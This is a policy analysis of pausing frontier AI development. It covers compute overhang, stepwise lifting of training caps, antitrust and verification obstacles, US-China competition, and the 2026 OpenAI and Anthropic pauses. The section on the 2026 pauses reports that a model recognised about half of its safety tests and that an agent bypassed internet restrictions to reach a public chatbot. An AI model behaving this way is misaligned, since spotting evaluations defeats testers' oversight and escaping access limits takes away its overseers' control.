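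Ideas would probably accumulate more slowly during a pause, because some methods show their value only in large training runs. But researchers might save several promising methods and try them together when the pause ended, which would make the result harder to predict.

History offers little guidance. The forum post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for technologies that caught up after an interruption and found few. Land speed records partly fitted the pattern, but the catch-up did not last, and few people had put much effort into setting them. The US Navy between the world wars looked somewhat similar, though for different reasons. None of these cases closely resembles an industry that keeps building its main input while a rule prevents it from using that input fully.

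A government could address the first premise directly by limiting chip production or purchases. Two other proposals would move chips to other work instead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests enforcing a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models. IFP, an American policy institute, proposes that companies shift compute and researchers towards spreading the use of AI if automated research passes a risk threshold. Both would slow new training, but companies could still build up chips, so neither would be enough to address the first premise.

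### Lifting a limit in steps

Governments or companies could also lift a cap gradually. For example, a two-year cap might leave a 25-fold gap between the largest permitted training run and the largest that hardware allows. If hardware keeps growing fivefold a year and the limit then rises 25-fold a year, the limit catches up after two years. Training runs would grow twice as fast as usual on a logarithmic scale, but without a single large jump, and developers could test their models at each stage.

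*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for moving slowly through the range of capabilities where efforts to reduce risk are most effective. Pausing before that range could be counterproductive if developers then rushed through it to catch up.

Amodei makes a similar point about 2023, when he thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to reveal much about the risks. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn so much from current models. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate an agreement with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, not one or two. If he is right, that much safety research might justify a larger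 jump in capability when the pause ends, provided the research succeeds.

Lifting a limit gradually requires someone who can enforce each step. Many of the obstacles are legal and political. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI, using the companies' public statements as evidence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, particularly when the company asking for a slowdown is winning. Verification is also difficult, because from outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground, where other countries could not reliably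 detect them.

Competition with China makes a US pause more likely to end early. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. It therefore argues that a US slowdown would also slow Chinese progress, and that the US would not necessarily lose its lead. Both estimates are well short of two years, so an American government might be tempted to end a two-year pause abruptly.

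### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that GPT-6 Astra was extremely good at hacking, according to Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. Safety testers then told the company they could not determine whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half of their tests, but OpenAI released it anyway. In September the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after several security failures. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that one agent had bypassed internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. At the end of November it was unclear whether this pause had ended.

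Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei says the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection against model theft, and was not responding to an incident. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the delay.

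Outsiders cannot check how much Anthropic slowed down. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, although Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on post-training anyway.

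These pauses were too short to test whether a pause causes a jump in capability once it ends. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows only about 20% in six weeks, which adds less than one point on the Epoch index. The published range for a single model can span more than ten points, so nobody could distinguish a catch-up of that size from measurement error. Even a year of stored compute at the same growth rate would add only about 6.5 points.
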